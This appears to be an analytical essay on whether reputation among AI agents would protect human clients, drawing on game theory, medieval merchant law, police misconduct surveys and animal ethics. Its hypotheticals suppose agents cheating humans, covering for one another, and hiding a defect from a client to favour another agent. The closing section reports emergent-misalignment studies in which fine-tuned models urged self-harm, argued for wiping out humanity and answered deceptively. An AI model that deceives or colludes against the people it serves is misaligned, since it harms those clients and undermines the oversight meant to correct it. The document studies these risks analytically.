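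Stewart and Raihani (2023), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, studied players who rely on their own experience of a group instead of on gossip. These players are more likely to help a member of a group if more of its members helped them in the last round. When the benefit of help was 20 times its cost, players remained more likely than not to help members of groups of up to about 50. When it was five times the cost, the limit was about 10. In a group of 50, one member's conduct changes the average by only 2 per cent, so a member who cheats hardly damages the group's reputation and suffers little for it. Outsiders can also suffer when conditions worsen, as some positive stereotypes turned negative when Stewart and Raihani suddenly cut the ratio of benefit to cost from 5 to 2.5.

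Players in this model stereotype to save mental effort, and they stop when remembering individuals takes little effort. An AI agent could easily consult thousands of individual records, so it may need stereotypes less than a person does. But it can consult them only if they exist, and ERC 8004 holds ratings of agents, not of their human clients.

### How agents and humans differ from the groups in these models

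The models mostly treat groups as interchangeable. Members of every group are donors and recipients equally often, give up the same amount when they help, and provide the same benefit. Agents and humans may differ in all these respects. Someone who books one cheap room can do little for Elm, while a company with a large travel budget may be worth more to it than any agent. If peers' verdicts depended on how much a client spends, peers might treat rich clients as insiders and poor ones as outsiders, and none of the models covers a group divided in this way.

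Exclusion in the models is also mutual, so a group that refuses to cooperate with outsiders loses the benefits of their cooperation. But humans may not be able to retaliate, because they can't tell which agents mistreat people or because they have come to depend on agents. Agents would then lose less by excluding humans than the models imply.

Masuda gives every group the same norm, and so do Nakamura and Masuda in their main analysis. But companies build their agents differently, and the agents may not agree on what they owe a human. Nakamura and Masuda also tested populations of 8 and 20 groups in which some groups used stern judging and the rest used simple standing. When b was twice c, the stern groups always had higher payoffs. When b was six times c, they had higher payoffs only if enough groups already used stern judging. If agents' norms competed in this way, low gains from cooperation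 would favour the norm that is harder on outsiders.

These models generally take the groups as given. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) notes the same of earlier work on stereotypes. But a double standard only works if observers can tell whether a wallet belongs to a person or a program. Separate news works even if they can't tell, as long as there are two sets of readers.

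I think the largest difference is that humans own the agents. In the models, norms and strategies spread because players copy whoever earns more, but in practice people and companies decide which agents to run. An agent that cheats people may have an excellent reputation among other agents, but its owner may still shut it down if the cheating drives away customers or makes the owner ashamed. Owners who profit from the cheating have less reason to step in, so in those cases other agents' opinions could matter a great deal.

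### How people treat outsiders

Experiments can test, at least in people, whether reputation stops at the group's edge. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues proposed that people favour insiders because they expect that a favour to one member may be returned by any other member, but not by anyone outside. They called this bounded generalized reciprocity. Masuda reviews their laboratory experiments, in which people helped insiders more even though they did not use information about anyone's past conduct. Nakamura and Masuda take the results to suggest that participants expected reputation to work only inside the group.

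Another experiment that Masuda discusses fits this account. Mifune, Hashimoto and Yamagishi had participants decide how much money to give to someone who had no say, and showed some of them a painting that resembled eyes. The painting increased gifts to insiders but not to outsiders, as one would expect if people care about being watched only when the recipient is an insider.

*Is participation in high-status culture a signal of trustworthiness?* sets Yamagishi's explanation beside social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their sense of who they are from their groups and so treat fellow members better. The difference matters for AI agents because Yamagishi's bounded generalized reciprocity requires only an expectation about who will return a favour, which an agent could learn from experience or from records, while social identity theory requires something like a self-image.

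If people favour insiders only to earn rewards from them, the preference should weaken when their choices are private. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, ran an online experiment with 18,411 people. According to ProSocial World (2021), participants played in pairs, each with 10 units of money whose value the researchers had matched across countries. Both players did better if both cooperated, but each was tempted to hold back. The partner was a compatriot, a foreigner or someone of unknown nationality. People cooperated more with compatriots, to a similar degree in all the nations studied. They did so in private as well as in public, so the desire for a good reputation cannot be the whole explanation.

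Reputation can still help outsiders without removing the preference for insiders. An earlier experiment, *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (2017), also varied the partner's nationality and whether the participant's reputation was at stake. Participants again trusted and cooperated with compatriots more. But when their reputation was at stake, they cooperated more with foreigners as well as compatriots, which a strict version of bounded generalized reciprocity would not predict.

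In these experiments, participants chose how to treat a partner, but agents that rate Elm would be bystanders. *Parochial altruism in humans* (Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr, 2006) studied bystanders in indigenous communities in Papua New Guinea. One person divided a sum of money with another, who had to accept the division. A bystander could then pay to reduce the divider's income. The researchers varied which of the three belonged to the same group.

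Bystanders protected victims in their own group much more than other victims, whichever group the divider came from. The case closest to an agent judging another agent that has cheated a human is the one where the bystander and divider share a group and the victim is an outsider. Bystanders punished less in this case than when all three belonged to the same group, according to Masuda's reading of the results. Dividers seem to have expected leniency from bystanders in their own group, and they broke the norm of fair sharing more often when such a bystander was watching.

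Masuda concedes that his model doesn't explain why bystanders defend members of their own group. His outside observers use one rule whether or not the victim belongs to their group, and because the model has infinitely many groups, the victim almost never does. If agents and humans are the only two groups, every human who sees an agent cheat a human shares a group with the victim. If the Papua New Guinea results apply here, humans would be the most willing to punish the agent, so the penalty would depend heavily on whether agents give weight to human ratings.

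The comparison is limited because bystanders in Papua New Guinea had to pay to punish, whereas an agent that refuses to help Elm saves money. Agents might therefore mark down conduct that people would not pay to punish. Experimental results on offenders are also mixed. In one experiment that Masuda discusses, people punished selfish insiders more heavily than selfish outsiders, but other experiments have found the reverse.

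### When bots are the outsiders

Researchers have also tested the reverse of Nadia's situation, with people as the judges and machines as the possible victims. The first experiment in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) placed 2,192 people in rings of four, each with two people and two bots. Each player gave between 0 and 10 tokens to one neighbour and received tokens from the other. Before giving, players saw how much the recipient had just given to someone else. The bots were simple programs that gave the same number of tokens that their recipient had given.

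Harrell and Traeger told about half of the participants which players were bots and let the others believe that everyone was human. Those who knew gave about half a token less on average. The drop came from people whose recipient was a known bot. Whether a bot or a person would later decide how much to give them in return made no difference, and participants cared about their reputations just as much when bots were present. But they thought known bots deserved help less, even when the bots had been equally generous.

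A second experiment, with 1,985 people, measured how helping a bot affected a person's reputation. Participants had one token at a time and could give it to someone after learning whether that person had helped a third player.

| What the other person had done | Participants who then gave that person a token |
|---|---|
| Helped a person | 68% |
| Refused to help a person | 16% |
| Helped a bot | 63% |
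| Refused to help a bot | 22% |

So how someone treated bots counted toward their reputation, but less than how they treated people. Helping a person instead of refusing raised the chance of a later reward by 52 percentage points. Helping a bot raised it by 41, about four fifths as much, even though the bots were programs with a robot picture and a letter for a name.

Even a modest reduction in the penalty for refusing outsiders can reverse the incentive to help them. Each token doubled in value when a player gave it away, so b was twice c. By the condition q > c/b, a player gains from giving only if a good reputation raises the chance of later help by more than 50 percentage points. If everyone's next donor behaved like these participants, each token given to a person would bring back 1.04 tokens on average, and each token given to a bot only 0.82. A selfish player would therefore help people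 and refuse bots, although the observers clearly disapproved of both refusals. If agents penalized the mistreatment of humans somewhat less than the mistreatment of agents, a selfish agent could likewise gain by mistreating humans.

Some of the discount may come from doubts about what a bot would do with money. Participants did not learn what happened to the tokens they gave to bots, and may have thought them wasted. Agents would have little reason to have the same doubt about humans. Harrell and Traeger measured only people's judgements, so their results don't show whether agents would apply a similar discount to humans.

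The discount may also depend on what people believe others expect. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* describes experiments in which people could punish someone for not sharing with a person or a bot, and later decide whom to trust with money. According to Harrell and Traeger's summary, people punished less when the victim was a bot, and sharing and punishing earned less trust when bots were involved. The main reason was that people were unsure what the norms were. Telling them how widely others agreed on the norm could narrow the gap in trust without changing the bots or the payoffs.

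## Groups that punish their own members for harming outsiders

Agents that care little about humans may still punish an agent that harms one. Suppose an agent called Elm cheats Nadia over a hotel room, and she can't tell one agent from another. She warns her friends not to trust agents with money, so Birch and Cedar, two agents that have never cheated anyone, lose customers. The two agents may then refuse to deal with Elm until it pays Nadia back, even if they don't care about her loss.

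This is in-group policing, in which a group punishes its own members for harming outsiders. An agent that cared about Nadia would lower Elm's rating even if humans never found out about the theft or could do nothing about it, but an agent that only wanted to protect agents' reputation would have no reason to in either case.

### What a good name is worth

In Masuda's model, where outsiders attach a single reputation to each group, favouritism is stable under norms that excuse members for refusing to help outsiders. Other norms lead to full cooperation, in which donors help insiders and outsiders alike. This is stable only if the donor's own group judges the donor's treatment of outsiders by simple standing, stern judging or a stricter norm that approves only of helping good recipients. The other groups must also judge the donor's group by simple standing or stern judging.

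Suppose again that b = 3, c = 1 and a share r = 0.8 of meetings are between agents. Ash could save 1 by refusing to help Nadia, but would then lose its good reputation among agents, which is worth 2.4 on average, so Ash helps. Humans would also think worse of agents if Ash refused. In a very large group, almost all of that loss would fall on other agents, so it gives Ash little reason to help, but it gives agents as a group a reason to keep penalizing members who refuse to help humans.

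Masuda explains the insiders' vigilance in this way, but the observers in the model don't choose their norm, and the analysis shows only that groups behaving differently would not earn more. Of the 270 stable combinations in which insiders always help one another, 18 produce full cooperation, and in another 12 donors help outsiders half the time. Eight of the 18 also passed a harder test, in which a whole group with a different norm joined the population.

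If everyone cooperates, a player earns b − c from one turn as donor and one as recipient. If players cooperate only inside their groups, each earns (b − c)r.

| Share of meetings within the group (r) | Full cooperation | Cooperation only inside | Gain from including outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

A group cannot get this gain just by telling its members to behave better, because no norm in the model supports both favouritism and full cooperation. If a developer trained one agent to help humans in a community that excused refusals, the agent would lose 1 each time it helped and get nothing back. The observers' norm would have to change too. Masuda found that only full cooperation is stable if observers use the same rule for all three judgements (of members' conduct towards insiders, of members'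 conduct towards outsiders, and of other groups). Using the same rule for only two is not enough. This result assumes that everyone agrees on the facts. In Nakamura and Masuda's model, favouritism can return under a single rule when groups keep separate records.

### The cost of watching

Observers in these models watch for free. Real agents would have to read complaints from humans, check the evidence and work out which agent was responsible. As an extension of Masuda's model, suppose this costs each agent an amount m over the same pair of turns. Policing then pays only while

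(b − c)(1 − r) > m.

If m is 0.1, r must be below 0.95. It must also stay above one third for the threat from other agents to work. As agents deal more with one another, they become better able to punish Elm but have less reason to do so. At r = 0.99, policing isn't worthwhile if it costs more than 0.02, or 1 per cent of what an agent earns under full cooperation. A community of agents could therefore stop protecting humans because its members deal more with one another, even if their attitude to humans hasn't changed.

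How quickly this would happen depends on how the cost of monitoring changes with the number of dealings with humans. A service that receives and verifies complaints from humans may cost about the same whether it handles ten a day or a thousand, which is the case the formula describes. But if agents pay an amount k only for each dealing with a human they check, the monitoring cost m equals k(1 − r). The 1 − r then cancels out, and policing is worthwhile whenever k is less than 2, however rarely agents deal with humans.

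Dealings with humans can be rare but valuable. If only one meeting in a hundred is with a human, but the human provides electricity or legal permission worth 101 instead of 3, the gain from including humans is 1 instead of 0.02.

Even when policing benefits the group, it may not be worthwhile for any single agent. Birch benefits from agents' good reputation whether or not it helps check complaints, so it would rather leave the checking to Cedar. A registry could solve this by charging every agent a fee and using the money to pay investigators.

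### Leaving the culprit to the other side

In 1996 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin used a related model to explain cooperation between ethnic groups. In the model, people are randomly paired with someone from their own group or the other group, and either partner can cheat. Everyone knows how members of their own group have behaved, but can't tell members of the other group apart.

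Fearon and Laitin found two ways to keep the peace between groups. One is fear of a spiral. If Elm cheated Nadia, humans would refuse to deal with any agent and agents would refuse to deal with any human, and because everyone expects this, nobody cheats. The other is in-group policing. Humans ignore what Elm did and keep dealing with agents, because they expect agents to identify and punish Elm themselves. Fearon and Laitin concluded from a range of examples that both occur in practice.

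A mistake does more damage under the threat of a spiral than under in-group policing. In a spiral, one misunderstanding between Ash and Nadia can end dealings between all agents and all humans. With in-group policing, Ash loses some business and everyone else carries on. In-group policing is also the larger threat to an agent that rarely needs humans. At r = 0.9, a spiral would take away a tenth of its dealings, while other agents could withdraw the remaining nine tenths.

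But if humans kept trusting agents whether or not anyone punished Elm, agents as a group would lose nothing if they stopped punishing members like Elm. Medieval merchants addressed this problem by giving the culprit's own community a chance to act and retaliating against the whole community if it didn't.

### Merchants who answered for one another's debts

The economic historian Avner Greif calls this arrangement the community responsibility system in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*. European merchants needed to lend to strangers from distant towns, but no court had authority over both sides, and local courts favoured local people. For example, a merchant from Pisa might borrow money in Florence and not repay it.

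1. The lender complained to the Florentine court, which examined the contract and questioned witnesses.
2. If the court believed the lender, it seized the goods of any Pisans in Florence and demanded compensation from Pisa.
3. Pisa's court made its own inquiry. If it agreed, it fined the debtor and used the money to pay for the lender's loss and Florence's costs.
4. Florence then returned the goods. If Pisa refused to pay, Florence kept them, and trade between the two towns stopped for a while.

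The lender needed to know only the borrower's name and town. Pisa's court represented Pisan merchants and had no special concern for Florentine lenders. The merchants would punish one of their own if future trade with Florence and the seized goods were worth more to them than the compensation and the cost of the inquiry. In Greif's account, courts gave outsiders a fair hearing because they were partial to their own side.

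The system also restrained people whom individual reputation could not. A merchant about to retire had no future business to lose, but his town did. An agent that plans to abandon its identity after one last theft is in the merchant's position, and a group that expects to keep trading could restrain it in the same way.

Surviving documents suggest the practice was widespread. In the early 1130s Henry I allowed Londoners to seize goods from the town, village or county of anyone who owed them money. By 1256, towns with about 65 per cent of England's urban population had charters that regulated such seizures. Greif counted 44 surviving Florentine trade treaties from before 1300, and 33 of them cover the practice. Even students in Bologna, who had nothing to do with the loans, asked for immunity from seizure in 1155.

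Towns sometimes disagreed in good faith about whether a debtor had paid. In 1238, Florence allowed a woman named Beatrice to retaliate against Pisa, which had denied her claim. Such disputes temporarily stopped trade, and in Greif's model this loss was necessary to deter both towns from lying. Florence could have invented debts if Pisa had paid every claim, and Pisa could have shielded its debtors if Florence had accepted every denial. Agents and humans who kept separate records would face the same difficulty whenever they disagreed about a complaint.

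### Why the towns gave it up

The system declined in the late thirteenth century, and Greif argues that this was partly because it had encouraged trade to grow. As towns grew and their merchants travelled more, it became harder to establish who belonged where. At the fair of St Ives in 1275, merchants from Leicester faced a demand to pay Thomas Coventry's debt, and swore he had never been one of them. Coventry then appeared at the fair, admitted that he was from Leicester and sued his accusers. Lenders began seeking other security. English merchants could register debts with the Crown, at some expense, and the surviving rolls contain one entry for 1257 and 43 for 1271.

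Rich merchants also wanted to leave the system. They gained little from it because they could borrow on their own reputations, and a foreign court could seize their goods abroad over somebody else's debt. After they gained control of Florence, they negotiated treaties to end collective liability for debts, and in 1279 most cities of Tuscany and several other regions agreed to abolish it.

England abolished collective liability for debts in 1275 and gradually made individuals answerable to royal courts instead. The change was costly. According to a statute of 1283, merchants had grown poorer because they had no quick way to recover debts. German towns had no central ruler able to provide an alternative, and some merchants hired feudal lords with private armies to collect their debts, which led to feuds. Frankfurt was involved in at least 229 of these feuds between 1380 and 1433.

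The agents with the best individual ratings are in much the same position as the rich Florentines. If Nadia can look up Birch's own record, Elm's theft doesn't hurt Birch, so Birch has no reason to police Elm. More accurate records of individual agents would therefore weaken in-group policing. Nadia would lose nothing if other agents already lowered Elm's own score for robbing her, or if a court made Elm's owner pay. Otherwise, better records would remove the only reason agents had to care about her complaint.

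### Which group an agent belongs to

A medieval town was a clear group. Outsiders could recognize its merchants, who travelled and lodged together and spoke their own dialect, and the town's court could punish them. Joining another town was slow and expensive. In Venice, for example, a newcomer had to pay taxes for at least ten years before becoming a citizen. AI agents could belong to several groups at once, none of which has all these features.

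| Possible group | How a human might recognize it | Who could punish a member |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | The agent or its operator names the model | The developer, by retraining or withdrawing the model |
| All models from one developer | The agent or its operator names the developer | The developer |
| One operator's fleet | The business's name, or a shared owner account | The operator, by shutting the agent down |
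| All AI agents | Any sign that the other party is a program | Other agents, by refusing to deal |

Copies of one model are a natural group to judge together because they probably share weaknesses. If one copy cheats when a client seems unlikely to complain, people have good reason to be wary of the rest. But different operators can give the same model very different instructions, and Nadia may not know which model runs Elm.

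An operator's fleet is most like a medieval town, since people already judge businesses by name and the operator can discipline every agent it runs. But a dishonest operator can close the business and open another far more easily than a medieval merchant could become a citizen of Venice. Punishment by an operator or developer may protect humans well, but it is ordinary management. Agents' opinions of one another matter only if agents in the same fleet or from the same developer refuse to work with the offender or report it.

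Without clear labels, people may blame AI in general. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked Americans to read a story about an assistant that either did routine work or installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. The assistant was a person in some versions and an AI in others. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the bad assistant lowered opinions of other assistants of the same type, by a similar amount for humans and chatbots.

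The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs or humans in general. Participants thought worse of all AIs after one behaved badly, but a human's bad behavior didn't lower their opinion of humans in general. They judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human. If people dealt with agents in the same way, much of the blame for a dishonest agent's conduct would fall on honest agents, giving them a stronger reason to police it.

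It would also make the relevant group very large. Suppose one developer supplies a tenth of all agents, and the reputation of AI depends on the average conduct of them all. At r = 0.6, the gain from including humans was 0.8 per agent. If only this developer's agents policed one another, each would gain roughly a tenth of that, 0.08, while they did all the monitoring. Agents from other developers would gain the same 0.08 without doing any.

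Manoli and colleagues measured attitudes after a short story, so their results do not show whether people would stop buying from agents. The experiments also did not let participants choose between developers or fleets. People who regularly use two competing services may learn to tell them apart, as they do with airlines.

### Blame for the innocent, and offences that stay hidden

Collective blame is unfair to those who did nothing wrong. If people avoid all agents because of Elm, the small business that runs Birch loses sales over a theft it could not have prevented. Medieval towns tried to reduce this problem. Under the charters of Pontefract and Leeds, a debtor whose default led to the seizure of a neighbour's goods had to compensate the neighbour or lose his property and his place in the town. By the early fourteenth century, Florence was giving foreign merchants a month to leave before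 it seized anything. Greif's model suggests that towns could make such concessions because trade had grown so much that the threat of losing it was a sufficient deterrent.

If agents reliably punish their own members for harming humans, innocent agents need not suffer, because humans can leave the offender to the other agents. But humans have to be willing to restore trust once the offender has been punished. If people shun every agent regardless, agents gain nothing by punishing the offender.

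A group that worries about its reputation may also lose less by hiding an offence than by punishing it. Suppose that agents would lose 2 units of trust if they punished Elm openly, because humans would learn of the theft, and 10 units if they covered it up and humans found out. Agents would then expect to lose less trust by hiding the theft whenever the chance of discovery is below one in five.

The medieval system largely avoided this danger because the victim started the process. A Florentine lender knew when a debt was overdue and complained to a Florentine court, so Pisa could not keep the matter quiet. Nadia could also complain, because she knows she has no hotel room. But Omar, and clients whom an agent has slightly overcharged, may never find out what happened or who did it, so they depend on insiders to report it.

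Police forces show that groups can be unreliable at punishing their own members for harming outsiders. *Decoding the Code of Silence* (Kutnjak Ivković, Haberfeld and Peacock, 2018) describes an informal ban among officers on reporting one another's misconduct. *PFEW survey exposes 'deep gaps' in misconduct handling and support for officers* (Jacques, 2026) reports that 21 per cent of 5,203 officers surveyed in England and Wales had been directly involved in a case of misconduct by another officer. Of those, 47 per cent had reported it and 45 per cent had not. Officers with less than five years' service were more likely to report than longer-serving officers (60 per cent compared with 45 per cent).

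The victims in these cases were other officers, so the survey shows that insiders can keep quiet even when one of their own is harmed. Many of them expected little help if they spoke up. Only 12 per cent of officers thought their force gave good support to witnesses and people who reported misconduct, and 42 per cent thought the support was poor. The survey doesn't measure how police respond when a colleague harms a member of the public.

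The seriousness of the offence also matters. In an older American survey described by the National Institute of Justice, police officers read 11 invented cases. Most said they would not report a colleague's less serious misconduct, but most said they would report theft, bribery or excessive force. The victim of excessive force is usually an outsider. Officers may be less willing to report real cases than they say they are in a survey.

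Agents might not develop a similar code. An officer who reports a colleague may have to keep working with that colleague for years, while an agent could file a report automatically and never meet the offender again. But agents that earn money from Elm, or share its owner, would have reasons to cover for it.

People who distrust their local police also can't switch to another force, whereas Florence could stop trading with Pisa. A group has much less reason to expose its own offenders when outsiders have to deal with it anyway. Nadia can avoid agents by booking her next hotel by telephone, but a patient whose only hospital schedules appointments through agents can't threaten to go elsewhere.

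## Treatment of the unprotected as evidence of character

Even when humans can't take their business elsewhere, other agents may have a selfish reason to care how Elm treats humans, because that treatment could show how Elm would treat another agent. The argument has three premises.

1. An agent that exploits someone who can't retaliate reveals a disposition to take advantage of others when it is safe.
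2. An agent with this disposition is more likely to cheat other agents.
3. Agents choose partners by how they expect those partners to behave.

If all three are true, agents will avoid Elm after it robs Nadia, even if none of them cares about Nadia and humans trust agents as much as before. No agent has to sacrifice anything for the group, since Birch avoids Elm to protect its own money.

### Indirect duties

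Philosophers have used a similar argument to explain why cruelty to animals is wrong even if animals have no moral standing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* calls such accounts indirect theories and lists Immanuel Kant and Peter Carruthers among their defenders. Kant told his students that a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work does not wrong the dog, but damages his own humanity, which he has a duty to show other people.

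Kant claimed that cruelty to animals hardens people, so that they treat one another worse, and that it shows what kind of heart they already have. Either claim would give Birch a reason to avoid Elm, but hardening requires Elm to change with experience. A program doesn't become crueller with practice unless someone trains its model further or its stored memories affect what it does next. *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004) objects that Kant's account depends on an empirical claim about hardening that may not be true.

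Carruthers gives another version in *Contractualism and Character*. For a contractualist, moral rules are the ones rational agents would agree on for dealing with each other. Animals can't take part in the agreement, so it gives them no rights. Carruthers imagines Astrid, an astronaut who has left the solar system for good and uses her cat as a dartboard. No other person will ever know, yet Astrid acts wrongly, because the act shows an indifference to suffering that could also have affected how she treated people. Rational contractors would care about such traits because people mostly act from habit or impulse, without working out what the rules require.

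This reason is weaker for an agent that weighs the consequences of cheating. Elm may have robbed Nadia only after estimating that nobody would heed her complaint, and may be honest with Birch because Birch's complaint would count. Birch can then infer from the robbery that Elm cheats when it expects to benefit. This is useful only for deals in which Birch would be as unprotected as Nadia was, such as Elm's last job before it abandons its identity, or work whose faults Birch can't detect.

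People seem to prefer partners who cooperate without calculating. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*, found that participants trusted such people more, and that these people were in fact more trustworthy.

### How much one case reveals

How far Birch should lower its opinion of Elm depends on how common exploitation is among good and bad partners. Call an agent trustworthy if it deals honestly with other agents, and suppose Birch starts with a 50 per cent estimate that Elm is trustworthy. If 10 per cent of trustworthy agents and 60 per cent of untrustworthy ones exploit humans, Bayes's rule, which revises a probability in light of evidence, gives

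(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/7, or about 14 per cent.

Among 100 trustworthy and 100 untrustworthy agents, 70 exploit humans, and only 10 of those 70 are trustworthy. If instead 90 per cent of trustworthy agents and 95 per cent of untrustworthy agents exploit humans, 90 of the 185 exploiters are trustworthy, so Birch's estimate that an exploiter is trustworthy falls only to about 49 per cent.

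| Trustworthy agents that exploit humans | Untrustworthy agents that exploit humans | Estimate after Elm exploits a human | Estimate after Elm passes up a chance to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 14% | 69% |
| 50% | 80% | 38% | 71% |
| 90% | 95% | 49% | 67% |

Elm is penalized only if the lower estimate changes what Birch does. With b = 3 and c = 1, Birch gains 2 from a pair of turns with a trustworthy partner and loses 1 from a pair with a cheat, so it should deal with Elm as long as its estimate is above one third. It would refuse in the first row of the table and accept in the other two. If 95 per cent of untrustworthy agents exploit humans, a single case of exploitation leads Birch to refuse Elm only if fewer than 47.5 per cent of trustworthy agents do the same.

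Further complaints would add little in the bottom row. It would take about 33 of them, each independent evidence, to bring the estimate down to 14 per cent. If Elm follows a fixed policy of overcharging humans, Birch learns almost nothing new from the second complaint.

The last column suggests another way to protect humans. Where nearly every agent exploits them, one that declines the chance stands out, and Birch's estimate rises to 67 per cent. A registry that recorded honest dealings with humans could therefore reward good treatment even where complaints had stopped mattering. But a few untrustworthy agents would also earn this credit, and they would have more reason to treat humans well once the credit was valuable.

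The rates in the table also depend on how observers respond to them. An agent that is honest with its peers but indifferent to humans will leave Nadia alone only while robbing her would lose it partners. If observers stop treating the robbery as a bad sign, such agents will start robbing humans. Exploitation will then be common among agents that are trustworthy with their peers, and observers will be right to ignore it. Two communities of identical agents could therefore settle into opposite habits, with cheating a human ruining an agent's reputation in one and not affecting it in the other.

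### How people judge cruelty to animals

Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, tested whether people can judge one act less wrong than another but still think worse of the person who did it. Sixty-eight students compared two men who had each learned that his girlfriend was unfaithful. One beat up his girlfriend, and the other beat up his girlfriend's cat. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that the two were equally bad, the students' ratings averaged 3.04 for the acts, meaning they thought beating the woman was worse, and 4.47 for the men's characters, meaning they thought the man who beat the cat was the worse person.

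In a second experiment, 273 adults each read about only one of the men and rated either his act or his character from 0 to 100, with 100 the worst. They rated beating the woman as the worse act (80, versus 73 for beating the cat), but gave the man who beat the cat the worse character rating (61, versus 51 for the man who beat the woman).

A victim's low status may therefore make an act more revealing. The students thought that beating a cat was rarer than beating a girlfriend, but those who thought it especially rare did not judge the man's character more harshly. This fits the Bayesian calculation, in which an act is strong evidence of bad character if it is much more common among bad people than among good ones, however rare it is overall. Tannenbaum and colleagues also cite research in which animal abuse strongly predicted other antisocial and illegal behaviour, so the students' inference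 was probably sound.

People will also pay to avoid a partner with a bad character. In another of Tannenbaum and colleagues' experiments, participants choosing a chief executive preferred a more expensive candidate to one who had asked for a frivolous perk, because they thought the request revealed something about the person.

Some evidence suggests that language models also choose partners by character. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) reports an experiment, controlled for capability, in which agents picked partners with different personalities. Agents with no assigned personality mostly chose the conscientious type. However, the agents were choosing by personality, not by how a candidate had treated a third party.

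### When the treatment of a whole class reveals nothing

The victim in Tannenbaum and colleagues' scenario was a pet. Carruthers argues that people in modern Western societies treat pets as honorary humans and teach children kindness by telling them not to hurt the cat, so cruelty to a pet is fairly direct evidence of a cruel disposition. In a society that strangled dogs slowly to improve the meat, the same act might not be evidence of how someone treated people.

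Other animals already have this position in Western societies. People don't generally distrust meat eaters, although most meat eaters know something about how farms treat animals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who object to puppy mills usually respond to comparisons with factory farms by saying that farmed animals are "just animals". *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a reply to the economist Scott Sumner, argues that most people seem aware of the ethical concerns about factory-farmed chickens, but that their response depends mostly on cost. Buying cheap chicken is like the bottom row of the table, since kind and unkind people do it at nearly the same rate.

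Carruthers goes further and argues that an act done from almost any legitimate, non-trivial motive is not evidence of a cruel disposition. A technician who tests detergents on animals, or a farmhand whose work causes them pain, is earning a living and may be as kind to people as anyone else. This is a serious problem for the argument that character would protect humans. Elm robbed Nadia for money, and if agents thought that humans had no standing, they would consider making money from humans an ordinary motive. Only pointless harm would look bad. Reputation would then give humans some protection from an agent that hurt them for no reason, but little from one that overcharged them for profit.

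Carruthers argues that people can separate how they treat animals from how they treat other people, partly because animals look and behave so differently. Babies and senile people share the human form, so someone indifferent to their suffering is almost certainly cruel. AI agents and humans don't share a form, but online both may appear as messages and payments, which could make it harder for an agent to be honest with one and dishonest with the other. Even so, similarity doesn't guarantee similar treatment. Carruthers admits that white racists may be indifferent to the suffering of black people and behave impeccably towards other white people. Slaveholders could likewise have a good reputation among their peers.

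### Loyalty to other agents

Some mistreatment of humans could even improve an agent's reputation. Carruthers counts loyalty to those close to us among the traits that rational contractors would want one another to develop. If Cedar is selling a hotel room with a broken shower, and Elm, which is advising Nadia, keeps quiet about the shower so that Cedar can make the sale, Cedar may see this as a favour. An agent that warned Nadia would look like a poor ally. Cedar's estimate of the probability that Elm is trustworthy should rise from 50 to 55 per cent if 60 per cent of trustworthy agents would keep quiet and only 50 per cent of untrustworthy ones would.

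This doesn't excuse the original theft, since Elm kept Nadia's money for itself. The danger is greater in schemes that benefit several agents, such as fixing prices or passing clients around for secret commissions. Even there, Cedar has reason to worry, because Elm betrayed Nadia while working for her, and Cedar may one day be Elm's client.

Agents may not be deeply loyal to their own kind. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested agents built on language models, varying whether they could see a shared history and group labels. Conformity explained the agents' favouritism better than group identity did. They copied the behaviour they had observed and extended it to strangers with the same label, but an individual's reputation took precedence where the model could keep track of it. If agents judge theft in the same way, they will shun Elm if they have seen others shun a thief, but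 not if they have seen others overlook theft.

### Whether bad conduct spreads in language models

The second premise needs evidence that an agent that behaves badly in one kind of case is likely to behave badly in others. Research on emergent misalignment provides some. Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on a small set of examples. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes the model behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity.

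Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 sets of bad examples, including insecure code and wrong legal advice. They tested each model for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject it was trained on. They scored the increase in bad answers as a share of the largest possible increase, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average score was 0.23, compared with −0.02 for models trained on good answers, in most cases to the same prompts. Anti-human answers, such as support for replacing human oversight, scored 0.23, and deception scored 0.43.

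The eight behaviours mostly rose together, and a single shared factor explained 77.5 per cent of the variation. But deception, which Birch would most want to predict, followed the overall pattern less closely than any other behaviour except help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one recent model, Gemma-4-31B, deception rose from about 70 per cent of scored answers to about 83 per cent, while anti-human answers rose only from zero to about 7 per cent. Another recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed on any measure, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture.

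Researchers have also looked for the cause inside the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity that pushed a model towards misalignment when strengthened. The training texts that activated this pattern most were quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related patterns in four other models. Strengthening a single pattern made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the source, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

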